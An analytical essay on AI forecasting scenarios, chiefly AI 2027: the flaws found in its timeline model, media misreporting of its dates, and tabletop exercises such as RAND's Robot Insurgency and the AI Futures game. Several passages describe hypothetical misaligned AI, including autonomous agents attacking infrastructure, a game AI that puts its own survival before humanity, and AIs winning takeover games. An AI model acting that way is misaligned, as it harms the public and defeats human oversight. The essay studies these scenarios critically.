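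A fairer calculation would leave out details that could be swapped and keep only the assumptions the outcome depends on. If four of the eight steps at 80% are swappable, the remaining four have a joint chance of 41%. Marcus tried to do this by choosing conditions he considered critical. But he also says that a late step would push the whole timeline back, perhaps by decades. If so, his tiny probability applies only to the events happening on schedule, and they could still happen later.

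Other stories can lead to the same outcome. If there were ten mutually exclusive routes to losing control of AI, each with a 2% chance, the total would be 20%. A story about one route would be quite unlikely to come true, even though the outcome it warns about is fairly likely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make outcomes reached through a series of likely steps seem more likely than equally probable ones that can come about in many unlikely ways. Someone who reads a single disaster story may therefore overestimate that disaster and underestimate all the others combined. They may also underestimate the chance of no disaster, which can come about in many ways too, most of which would make dull stories.

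### Surprise attacks and other possibilities

Security planners faced these problems before anyone wrote AI 2027. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn them about "futurethink", their word for using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. They draw on the conjunction research and add that a frightening scenario can lead officials to confuse what could happen with what probably will, and to stop asking about probability at all. They also think officials may anchor on one scenario even when they receive several, a concern the AI Futures Project shares.

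As an example, Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who wrote in 1989 that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 had assumed a surprise attack on the United States. They think such an attack was highly unlikely, and argue that planning for it encouraged governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert and design their procedures for speed, which made an accidental launch more likely. Something similar could happen with AI if officials who expect China to steal a model and race ahead cut their own safety checks to save time.

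The 90% figure reflects what people wrote and doesn't measure what they believed. RAND's analysts may have concentrated on surprise attacks because preparation mattered most there, just as CFG left out worlds where open models do no harm. But an official who judged the danger by the number of scenarios he received would have been badly misled.

Some leaders have acted on fiction. According to Montgomery and Nelson, after seeing the film *WarGames*, Ronald Reagan asked how secure America's nuclear command system was, and Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. Nobody has shown that reading AI 2027 had a comparable effect on Vance. Clinton's case shows that a bad forecast can prompt a reasonable decision, since a country may need better biodefence whether or not the novel's virus could exist.

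Montgomery and Nelson still want planners to use scenarios, because relying on probabilities has also failed. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI and the Federal Aviation Administration did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they considered the plot highly unlikely. People tend to round small probabilities down to zero, and for new technologies they often have no good estimate. In such cases, Montgomery and Nelson recommend what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking, in which planners consider what an event would do and how people would cope with it, regardless of how likely it is.

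Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash over decisions. Hospitals would have the same problem in a natural epidemic, so the lesson was useful even to someone who thought a smallpox attack almost impossible. The official looking for a plan for a stolen AI model can use AI 2027 in the same way, by asking which office would hear of the theft first. He needs to know how likely the theft is only when he decides how much to spend on the plan.

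To keep such exercises sensible, Montgomery and Nelson want scenarios to change as little of the present world as possible and to avoid "heroic assumptions" about technology, organisations or politics, such as the assumption that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence runs away from human control. This advice would exclude the second half of AI 2027. In 2020, it would probably also have excluded a story in which AI writes almost all the code at leading AI companies by 2026, as Kokotajlo told the Senate it now does. The advice about organisations has held up better. Montgomery and Nelson stress how slowly governments buy, test and adopt new systems, whereas in AI 2027 the White House and the Pentagon reorganise themselves around OpenBrain within months.

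### The Citrini memo

In February 2026 a fictional AI scenario appeared to move the stock market. On a Sunday, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, who can no longer afford to spend. Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the results: American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38%. The essay spread widely, and American shares fell sharply on Monday, 23 February.

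Commentators disagreed about how much of the fall the scenario had caused. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called it the primary reason, and noted that it came with a clear statement that it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said more cautiously that the dip may have been "partly caused" by a work of fiction. Uncertainty about President Trump's tariffs was also unsettling investors that day, and according to TheStreet, the financial media spent most of Monday blaming that uncertainty. Investors were already nervous after several waves of selling set off by AI over the previous year. FXStreet (2026) saw the episode mainly as a sign that expectations had been stretched and traders were adjusting their positions.

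Even if the essay did cause part of the fall, investors may have sold without believing it. A trader who raises his estimate of the chance of a 38% crash from just 3% to 5% increases his expected loss by 0.02 × 38%, or about 0.8% of the value of his shares, which is enough to justify selling at Friday's price. Another trader may think the essay is nonsense and sell anyway because he expects others to panic. The price would fall by the same amount whether the first trader had learned of a danger he had overlooked or had found an old danger easier to picture.

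## Whether readers without technical training can check the assumptions

Whether the first trader was right to raise his estimate depends on assumptions about jobs and spending that few people could check over a weekend. AI 2027 is easier to examine because its team published the calculations and code behind its most important date, the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027. The research supplement gave a wide range of dates, the story gave a month, and newspapers reported a year. People with very different training have tried to check the date at different stages.

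### From 15 minutes to ten years

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set a demanding definition. With 5% of its computing power, a company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. They used two methods to estimate when this would happen, and the simpler one extends METR's measurements.

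In March 2025 the longest "time horizon", METR's term for the length of task an AI system can complete, was 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's kind of task, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. A working year is 2,000 hours, so Lifland's threshold is 80,000 times the March 2025 horizon, or a little over 16 doublings. Both forecasters assumed that a doubling took about 4.5 months, so reaching that threshold would take about 73 months.

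In AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the team calls a nice straight line "a great place for a forecast to start". A steady doubling time is a straight line on METR's graph, whose vertical axis rises by multiples. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is

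4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

For Lifland's 16 doublings this comes to 37 months, about half as long as with steady doubling. Counting from March 2025, and before any other adjustment, the middle values give these dates:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 working months | About 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
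| Lifland: 10 working years | About 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The main argument for the faster curve was that going from one-month projects to two-month ones takes few new skills, whereas going from one day to two is harder. Lifland and Jurkovic admitted that this might not carry over to AI. They added about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release, and sped everything up to account for AI's help with research. A computer repeated the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from their ranges. Half of Lifland's runs reached a superhuman coder by August 2027.

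He put more weight on the other method, which starts from the date AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and adds the estimated time to close each remaining gap. He allowed three months for handling large codebases, for example, and six for working without outside feedback. That gave a median of December 2028.

### Fifteen nanoseconds

In June 2025 titotal, a blogger with a background in computational physics, published a very long attack on both methods, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal pointed out that the faster curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. Because 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the total time can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings a superhuman coder needs. The starting point also has little effect on the date in the bare formula, where making the first AI system 60 billion times worse delays Lifland's date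 by only eight months. A Reddit user had made the same change in the simulation by replacing the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The team replied briefly within days and at length in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It argued that the test changes one number when it should change two together. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a system that can only do 15-nanosecond tasks should start with a much longer doubling time. By the same formula, it would then need about 160 years just to reach 15-minute tasks.

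This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time. The calculation for Lifland's threshold gives 51 months with 5% and 22 months with 20%. The team treated 10% as exact in the original model and conceded that its choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. titotal also finds an infinite horizon absurd, since it would mean succeeding at tasks that take a person forever. The team replies that the horizon measures AI against people, so it has no upper limit for a system that beats them at tasks of every length. A patient reader can follow both arguments but can't settle the disagreement with METR's eleven data points.

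titotal's most productive test was to run the model backwards. For 2022 it gave a research speed of about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The team's December reply traced this to a bug. The code had to estimate how much AI would speed up research at each stage between the present, when the multiplier was 1.1, and the superhuman coder, when Lifland expected 8.5. Halfway there it used 3.06, the geometric mean of those two figures. Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87.

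Fixing the bug moved the median by nine months. Another reader, Peter Johnson, had already prompted larger changes, mainly to how the model handled diminishing returns. Together the corrections moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The team paid each critic $500. It maintains that 30% is still a serious possibility, which is true, but readers in April 2025 saw a figure of about 55%.

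titotal also showed that the team's widely shared graph did not come from the model. Its caption said each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the code used 10%. And although the supplement fits a curve to RE-Bench scores, the code never used that curve, because the forecasters had entered their own dates. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word on finding the dates in a table elsewhere in the supplement. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement but agreed that the write-up should have been clearer.

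None of this took expertise in AI, which titotal claims not to have. The original code was only about 300 lines long, and the 45-month limit can be worked out with school mathematics. But it did take a lot of spare time, enough experience with simulations to think of running this one backwards, and help from Lifland, who checked the critique for errors before publication. Suspicion alone was not enough. *The practical value of flawed models* also looked at the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to almost zero because it looked suspicious, but missed how strange the curve was.

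Over 100 people had commented before publication without catching these problems. Johnson's changes are dated five weeks after publication but appeared on the website only in June, unannounced. titotal's critique came eleven weeks after publication, and the team took eight months to give a full account of the bug. Most of the scenario's early readers presumably never saw the corrected figures.

### The most likely year and the newspapers

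Readers could see without any mathematics that March 2027 was an early date. A table near the top of the supplement gives three overall forecasts for the superhuman coder, with medians of 2028 from Jurkovic, 2030 from Lifland and 2033 from FutureSearch. Two of the three ranges extend beyond 2050. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch attributed its later date partly to the work of dividing a project among many agents and combining the results. It also warned that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

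In the models behind the story, the modal year came well before the median. Lifland's results before and after the May revision were:

| Model | Most likely year | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler model, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 |
| Simpler model, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 |
| Preferred model, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 |
| Preferred model, May 2025 | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 |

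The simpler model's median moved later by a year and a half, while its most likely year moved from 2026 to 2027, the year in the title. A reader who looked only at the title would think the forecast had held up under testing, although it had barely been tested.

The caveat was easy to miss at publication. The story's first footnote described 2027 as something like the authors' mode (most likely year), according to a comment that quotes it on the LessWrong copy of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The supplement described 2027 as one of the most likely years. The November 2025 note put the point in the introduction, where readers would easily see it, but by then people had been discussing the scenario for more than seven months.

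The note did not prevent another misunderstanding when the team released a new model at the end of December, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists their mistakes. By its account, the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Mirror compared the old modal year with new results based on medians. They also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the new website had calculated from Lifland's numbers.

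These mistakes can more than double the apparent change. Lifland's median for AGI moved about three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035, but someone who compares the 2027 in the title with 2035 would see a delay of eight years. The team accepts part of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or new modes. The website now shows Kokotajlo's numbers by default.

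Even a careful intermediary got a detail wrong. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for an exemplary critique and passed its findings on to a larger audience. But he wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. According to the team's record, Kokotajlo made that change in February 2025, two months before publication.

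Much less is documented about officials. Neither Vance in his interview nor anyone at the House hearing cited a date from AI 2027, so most of the misreporting was in newspapers. There is no evidence yet that a government planned around the date.

### Later, then earlier

The team's record since publication is mixed, and readers can follow much of it in the AI Futures Project's January list of its medians for AGI:

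| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of these changes reflect news about AI, and others reflect corrections to the model. Lifland's move to 2033 was partly a response to such corrections. The replacement model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. A headline about a delay doesn't show whether AI is progressing more slowly than expected or the model has been corrected, which matters to readers deciding how far to trust the forecasters.

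In spring 2026 the team moved its dates earlier again because coding had progressed faster than it expected. In its latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the team moved them slightly earlier still and said it felt somewhat more confident.

The milestones have changed too. The newer model forecasts an "Automated Coder", which exists once the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This differs from the earlier test of 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed. Kokotajlo gave the Senate even odds of automated AI research by the end of 2028, but that is another milestone, so the forecast is not directly comparable with his January date for AGI.

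The AI Futures Project also graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The team later revised its estimate to "more like 75%". Anyone can turn these figures into dates. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, and at 75% it would arrive around November 2027. This calculation assumes that everything in the scenario happens in the same order, only more slowly. The team graded its own predictions, but it had published specific numbers in advance, so outsiders could dispute the grades.

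The forecasters' critics are harder to grade, though Marcus did make a concrete prediction. In mid-2025 he expected systems like Agent-1 to remain in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. If Kokotajlo's account to the Senate is right, agents left that phase much sooner, at least in programming. Marcus also thought it would be astounding if such systems contributed fundamentally new ideas to AI by the end of 2025. That claim is hard to score because nobody keeps a count of such ideas.

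titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, on the grounds that precise dates would only encourage overconfidence. The critique instead sketched six curves that arguably fit METR's data, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from mid-2026 to never, and endorsed none of them. The physicist did write an alternative scenario, "Slopworld", for the team's contest, but said it was not a forecast. This is a reasonable position for someone who thinks the future of AI is too uncertain to date. It also means that events can embarrass the AI Futures Project and Marcus but not titotal, and readers should allow for that when they compare records.

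### Why a good start proves little about the ending

Suppose a reader gives AI 2027's whole account a 20% chance of being roughly right. In a rival account, AI becomes very good at coding and research, then slows down for lack of computing power and judgement. If the events of 2025 and 2026 had an 80% chance of happening under AI 2027 and a 60% chance under the rival, seeing them should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to only 25%. The figures are invented, but in general, evidence supports an account only to the extent that it was less likely under competing accounts, and many people who reject the intelligence explosion also expected AI to get better at programming.

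titotal shows the same thing with two curves, each fitted to METR's data with three adjustable numbers. Both match the past almost equally well. By 2030 one predicts an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The team's response praised titotal's discussion of how many futures fit the data, and said it would have been at home on the team's own blog.

The later chapters of AI 2027 depend on assumptions about research speed, control and government, and a correct forecast for the coding benchmark SWE-bench doesn't test any of them. The next informative evidence would be about research speed. If AI writes nearly all the code but algorithms still improve at about their old rate, that would seriously weaken the scenario, even if it was right about coding.

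### Who can do the checking

Readers without technical training can check more of the assumptions themselves than they might expect from the length of the supplements. They can compare the date in a title with the table of medians behind it. They can ask whether a reported date is a mode or a median, whose it is, and what has to happen by then. They can also write down the dated predictions and check them a year later. Someone with no view on neural networks could have learned this way that the scenario's predictions were too fast and Marcus's were too slow.

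Readers without technical training probably can't tell whether a model's result comes from data or from its authors' judgement, so they depend on the authors to say so. Under titotal's post, a commenter complained that smart people's intuition about a date is a different kind of evidence from a simple extrapolation of a trend. Lifland replied that he had hesitated to add a prominent disclaimer because outsiders might conclude that the forecast was useless, when he thought it quite informative. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. In December 2025 the team added the disclaimer, and Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement now states near the top that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". That sentence is more useful to a lay reader than the code, and the team could have included it from the start.

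Readers without technical training needed someone else to find the bug, and the people who have done this work were mostly volunteers. titotal and Johnson examined the model for a $500 reward that neither could count on, and Mowshowitz relayed the results. METR supplied the measurements but did not audit what forecasters built on them. Sarma and colleagues write that AI forecasting lacks independent validation of influential models. They recommend adversarial testing, like that used for climate and economic models, by institutions independent of the organisations whose futures the models predict. A standing group of that kind could have run the model backwards before publication, in days rather than months.

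Such a group would be less help in checking the scenario's political claims. titotal could test the timelines model because it gives an answer for any number someone enters, even an implausible one, but the claims about Congress and the White House have no inputs to change. Checking them would take people who have worked in those institutions, and some way of having them face the decision themselves.

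## What tabletop exercises test and what their designers fix

A tabletop exercise can have former officials make the political decisions that a model leaves out. In AI 2027, a committee votes 6–4 on whether to keep using Agent-4. Someone playing a member of that committee has to cast a vote, defend it, and listen to people who would vote the other way, rather than just read the result. A player who has held the job can also refuse to make a decision that no real official would make, even if the story depends on it. Playing should therefore expose weak political assumptions better than reading does. But the designers choose the crisis and which decisions to leave to the players, so players can refuse only those decisions.

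### Two hours on the Principals Committee

In RAND's Day After AGI series, players act as the Principals Committee, the senior members of the US National Security Council who advise the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes one scenario that RAND ran four times with different players, starting in spring 2025.

Ten to sixteen players meet for two hours, without preparation. Each takes a post on the committee and represents its interests, but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players have to assume that technology and world politics have otherwise hardly changed.

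The first turn opens with an expert's briefing. A huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead, other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies can't say who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss options that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and agree on advice for the President.

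The second turn takes place a week later. A new briefing confirms that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The committee advises the President again. The facilitator then asks the players what they now think of their first advice, and in some sessions they also work backwards to identify what the government could have done before the crisis. Notetakers record the whole discussion.

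This exercise has almost no adjudication, the wargamers' term for deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves, because RAND's team wrote both turns in advance. A committee that wanted to shut down every robot in the country hears essentially the same second briefing as one that wanted to send ships to the Taiwan Strait. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) uses "decision game" for a short exercise in which players' choices serve mainly as material for discussion. Such games are quick to run and good for collecting opinions, but players never find out whether their advice would have worked.

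A tabletop exercise can show players what they would need to know. In all four runs, players first wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a move on Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A few measures made sense in every case, such as isolating suspect datacentres and better defending power and water systems.

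Players in every run also doubted that the government could carry out a large coordinated shutdown. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, and expected to depend on the companies, some of them foreign, that made and operated them. Players who want to order a shutdown soon have to ask whom to call, so the exercise exposes a problem that can go unnoticed when a policy paper recommends "shutting down affected systems".

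The agreement on finding the culprit is less impressive because the designers had withheld the culprit's identity. Many players also concluded that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but they had already learned from the second briefing how far it had spread. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because the potential harm was large, although it is unclear what form it might take. The attacker in the exercise had no owner, whereas the AI agents that broke into a company's systems in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, so senators could discuss who should pay.

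By the report's count, 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. All eleven players in the fourth run were officials, but only one of the twelve in the third was. Smith and colleagues report what "participants" said without separating officials from the other players, so it would also be wrong to describe all this as the view of officials.

They also do not claim to have found the best policies, which they say would take many more runs. Their list of useful capabilities includes only what came up in discussion, and they made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, so the four sessions were not identical. Next they want to give some players a tool that identifies the attacker quickly, or better protected infrastructure, and see whether it helps. This would be a game of "alternative conditions", which compares decisions under different circumstances, in a classification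 of policy games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The first four runs were closer to "system exploration", which draws out how experts think a problem works.

### Facts and claims in the briefing

Two other scenarios in the series show how much depends on a briefing's wording. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because it has passed a threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

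Players were free to question the company's account, and they asked whether its technical claims were true, what AGI meant, and whether the first country to reach it would keep its advantage. Their advice depended on their answers. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted to act aggressively and bypass the government's usual procedures. Those more concerned about safety were prepared to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. AI 2027 settles this disagreement for its readers by having the President and his advisers agree that AGI is probably imminent.

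In Two Moonshots, the most doubtful premise came from a company with something to gain, so players treated it as a claim rather than a fact. Robot Insurgency presented it as a confirmed finding that AI agents were responsible, and players moved on to the response. Designers who want officials to examine a premise can have a character assert it.

The largest and most recent of the three sets consists of ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject specialists, summarised in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The participants disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changed biological threats or merely made existing ones worse, and about whether to restrict AI models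 or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning. Like the lesson of Dark Winter, this recommendation holds even if the scenario's premise is wrong, so it is little help in deciding what to do about AI.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Players' decisions have consequences in Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere have developed since 2018. In the structured version, two teams play governments, such as America and China, and two play technology companies. The players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, asks them to act as that government or company might. Each round, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort over a "technology tree", a chart of which advances make others possible. With only two actions, teams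 must leave some problems alone, as real governments do. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others chose. The facilitator then works out the results, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

A round usually represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen. A team that ignores security in the first round may therefore lose its research to a rival in the third and have to play the remaining rounds with that loss. RAND's players never face the consequences of their own mistakes.

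Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, that three senior facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. An elicitation specialist asked the facilitators what they had learned. The facilitators said that races between teams were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Teams often negotiated agreements, which then came under strain. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

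These lessons are plausible, but the facilitators acknowledge that they are based on recollection. Three of the four authors had also helped to develop the game. Memory is weak evidence of what "often" happens, because a game that ends in war is easier to remember than one that ends in compromise. A count of how many games produced an agreement, and how many of those agreements lasted, would have been more useful than more hours of play.

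The players were also unrepresentative of government. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), facilitators found them by word of mouth, mostly in circles already interested in AI risk, and 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Players who have read the same papers as the designers may well make the moves the designers expect.

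A larger problem is that the designers built the race into the game. They gave several powerful teams conflicting aims, hid the teams' choices from each other, and allowed AI technologies to advance rapidly. This saves time and gives players something to react to, but it also means the game can show how people behave in a race, not whether there will be one. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) missed this distinction when it reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. There would be some evidence for that alarm if players still raced after the designers slowed the technology tree and let teams see each other's research.

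### The AI Futures Project's dice

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, with journalists among the players. The game starts after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, two of the most disputed events in AI 2027. AI then improves at the speed the scenario forecasts.

The AI researcher Steven Adler describes one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people sat round a table, playing roles that included the President, his chief of staff, and a representative of everyone working on AI safety. Each round took half an hour and covered a few months. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. He got a system that wasn't evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity. He admits that his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's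 would be.

Using dice to set the AI's goals is sensible, since nobody can say what goals such a system would have, and it allows some games to start with a well-meaning AI. But the designers still have to decide which goals to list and how likely each should be. If four of the six faces produce a misaligned system, about two-thirds of games will have one, and players who lose several times in a row may conclude that misalignment is likely in reality, even though the designers chose those odds.

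One player has described two of these games with different starting positions. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be, and the humans won easily after it led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. The AIs easily won the second game, in which China's government had these qualities instead and America and its companies behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality.

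The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. America had more computing power and more influence abroad, so China would accept almost any American proposal for a pause that gave it a share of the future. When China wanted a pause and America preferred to race, China had nothing to offer America and could not persuade even trading partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. The second game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Kokotajlo thought China's side could have played more boldly.

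This is an anecdote about two games, and their opposite results could be luck. If the starting position made no difference and each side had an even chance of winning, two games would end differently half the time. The AI's goals were also drawn at random. Still, the player's explanation is plausible, and it matters for Plan A because Friedman's main objection to that plan was that Washington would reject the deal. Repeating a game in which Washington wants the deal from the start cannot test that objection.

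| | Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the designers | The attack, its cause and how far it spreads | Conditions like a race; which technologies lead to which | The pace of AI; the coder and its theft; which goals the AI can draw |
| Open to the players | Advice to the President | Research, policy, treaties and sabotage | What governments, companies and the AI do |
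| What decides the next event | A briefing written in advance | The facilitator, using the teams' resources | Mainly the players and the facilitator |
| Time covered | One week | Often 10–14 years | A few months per round |

The disputed assumptions about technology are nearly all in the first row. For example, a player who doubts that a superhuman coder will speed up research many times over has no move in the AI Futures game to express that doubt. Players can overturn much of the politics, the part of AI 2027 with the least support, so the exercises test something that AI 2027's supplements leave out.

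### Finding a flaw and accepting a premise

Designers can point to real discoveries. The lie detector that led to a coup surprised Kokotajlo's team, and RAND's players noticed that nobody had a list of machines to switch off. In the second of the two AI Futures games, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories far more important. If Taiwan adds 3% to the world's stock of chips each month and a war destroys two-thirds of that stock, the same monthly output equals 9% of what remains. One player pointed out that a new kind of AI that needed different chips could have a similar effect without any missiles.

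Discoveries like these have the form "if this happens, that follows", and someone who was not in the room can check them afterwards. They don't depend on who won or whether the game was realistic in other ways. They are the most reliable thing an exercise produces, and the reason it can be worth running even on a far-fetched premise.

The finding that an AI takeover is likely, or that countries will race, depends more on the exercise's premises, which players have to accept in order to play. Readers of a scenario can stop if they find a step absurd, but a player who objects holds up a dozen busy people, so most players will probably keep quiet. After several hours of acting as though superintelligence were months away, they may find the idea more natural. The player who described the two games doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the exercise, but that player knew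 the subject well enough to have an independent opinion.

On its page about *Intelligence Rising*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge lists three functions for the game, the first of which is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams. That is a legitimate aim for teachers who believe that officials neglect a danger. But an official who comes away convinced has responded as the designers intended, so his conviction is no evidence that they are right.

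The quality of adjudication matters too. Another participant in an AI Futures exercise wished the game gave accurate responses to players' ideas, and found it limited by how much time the game master had to make quick rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that some games appoint separate adjudicators, partly to keep players from becoming sceptical of the facilitator. This could help with political moves if the adjudicators had worked in the institutions concerned. But it would be a loss if better adjudication also made players less sceptical about the pace of AI, which no adjudicator can settle.

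A simple remedy would be for the facilitator to hand out a list of everything the designers had fixed and ask each player how probable each item is, once before the briefing and again at the end. All the players would then know what the game had assumed, and anyone who raised an estimate would have to explain which event in the game was evidence for it.

### Measurements of what players believe

According to CSER, the developers of Intelligence Rising also survey participants before and after the exercise, and planned to publish the results shortly. The 2025 paper still described an evaluation of the game's effect on players as forthcoming, and no results appear to have come out since. Until they do, claims that the game changes minds rest on the facilitators' impressions and on testimonials like the title of Adler's post. RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency focus on what players said they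 needed and don't compare players' beliefs before and after the game.

Researchers have also measured how beliefs change at other kinds of event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard. The median estimate of AI's existential risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the wide bands exaggerate the change, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. The audience was already worried before the event, which suggests that it attracted people inclined to agree.

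Reading had less effect in another study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked people with a technical background in AI to rate various statements before and after reading a short text, and found no significant change. This doesn't show that attending something persuades people more than reading does, because the readers were specialists, while most of the Harvard audience came from outside academia. Specialists may be harder to persuade, and a short text may have less effect than a story that someone spends an evening with.

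A proper comparison would randomly assign similar officials to play an exercise, read a narrative of the same events, or read a plain briefing. All three groups would give probabilities for the main premises before the session, immediately after it and six months later. They would also list the assumptions the outcome depended on. If the players listed more assumptions than the readers, and their probabilities had not risen simply because they had spent an afternoon acting out the story, the case for exercises would be strong. Nobody seems to have run such a comparison, though RAND alone has run 20 sessions of the three scenarios described here.

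### Players who meet once

Exercises have a clear advantage over published stories as boundary objects because everyone in the room hears the same briefing and argues about the same decision. Exercises therefore pass the core test more easily than AI 2027, from which each group remembered a different part. In Two Moonshots, players found out that they meant different things by AGI and that their advice depended on which meaning they used.

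There is less evidence about how people use the exercises. The AI Futures Project says its exercise has informed its own thinking, and AI doctoral programmes have trained students with Intelligence Rising, which is a real use for those who run them. Officials, however, have not used an exercise merely by attending it. Players in RAND's exercise asked for plans to disconnect infrastructure, speak to the public and contact other governments, but Smith and colleagues do not report that any agency has since written one.

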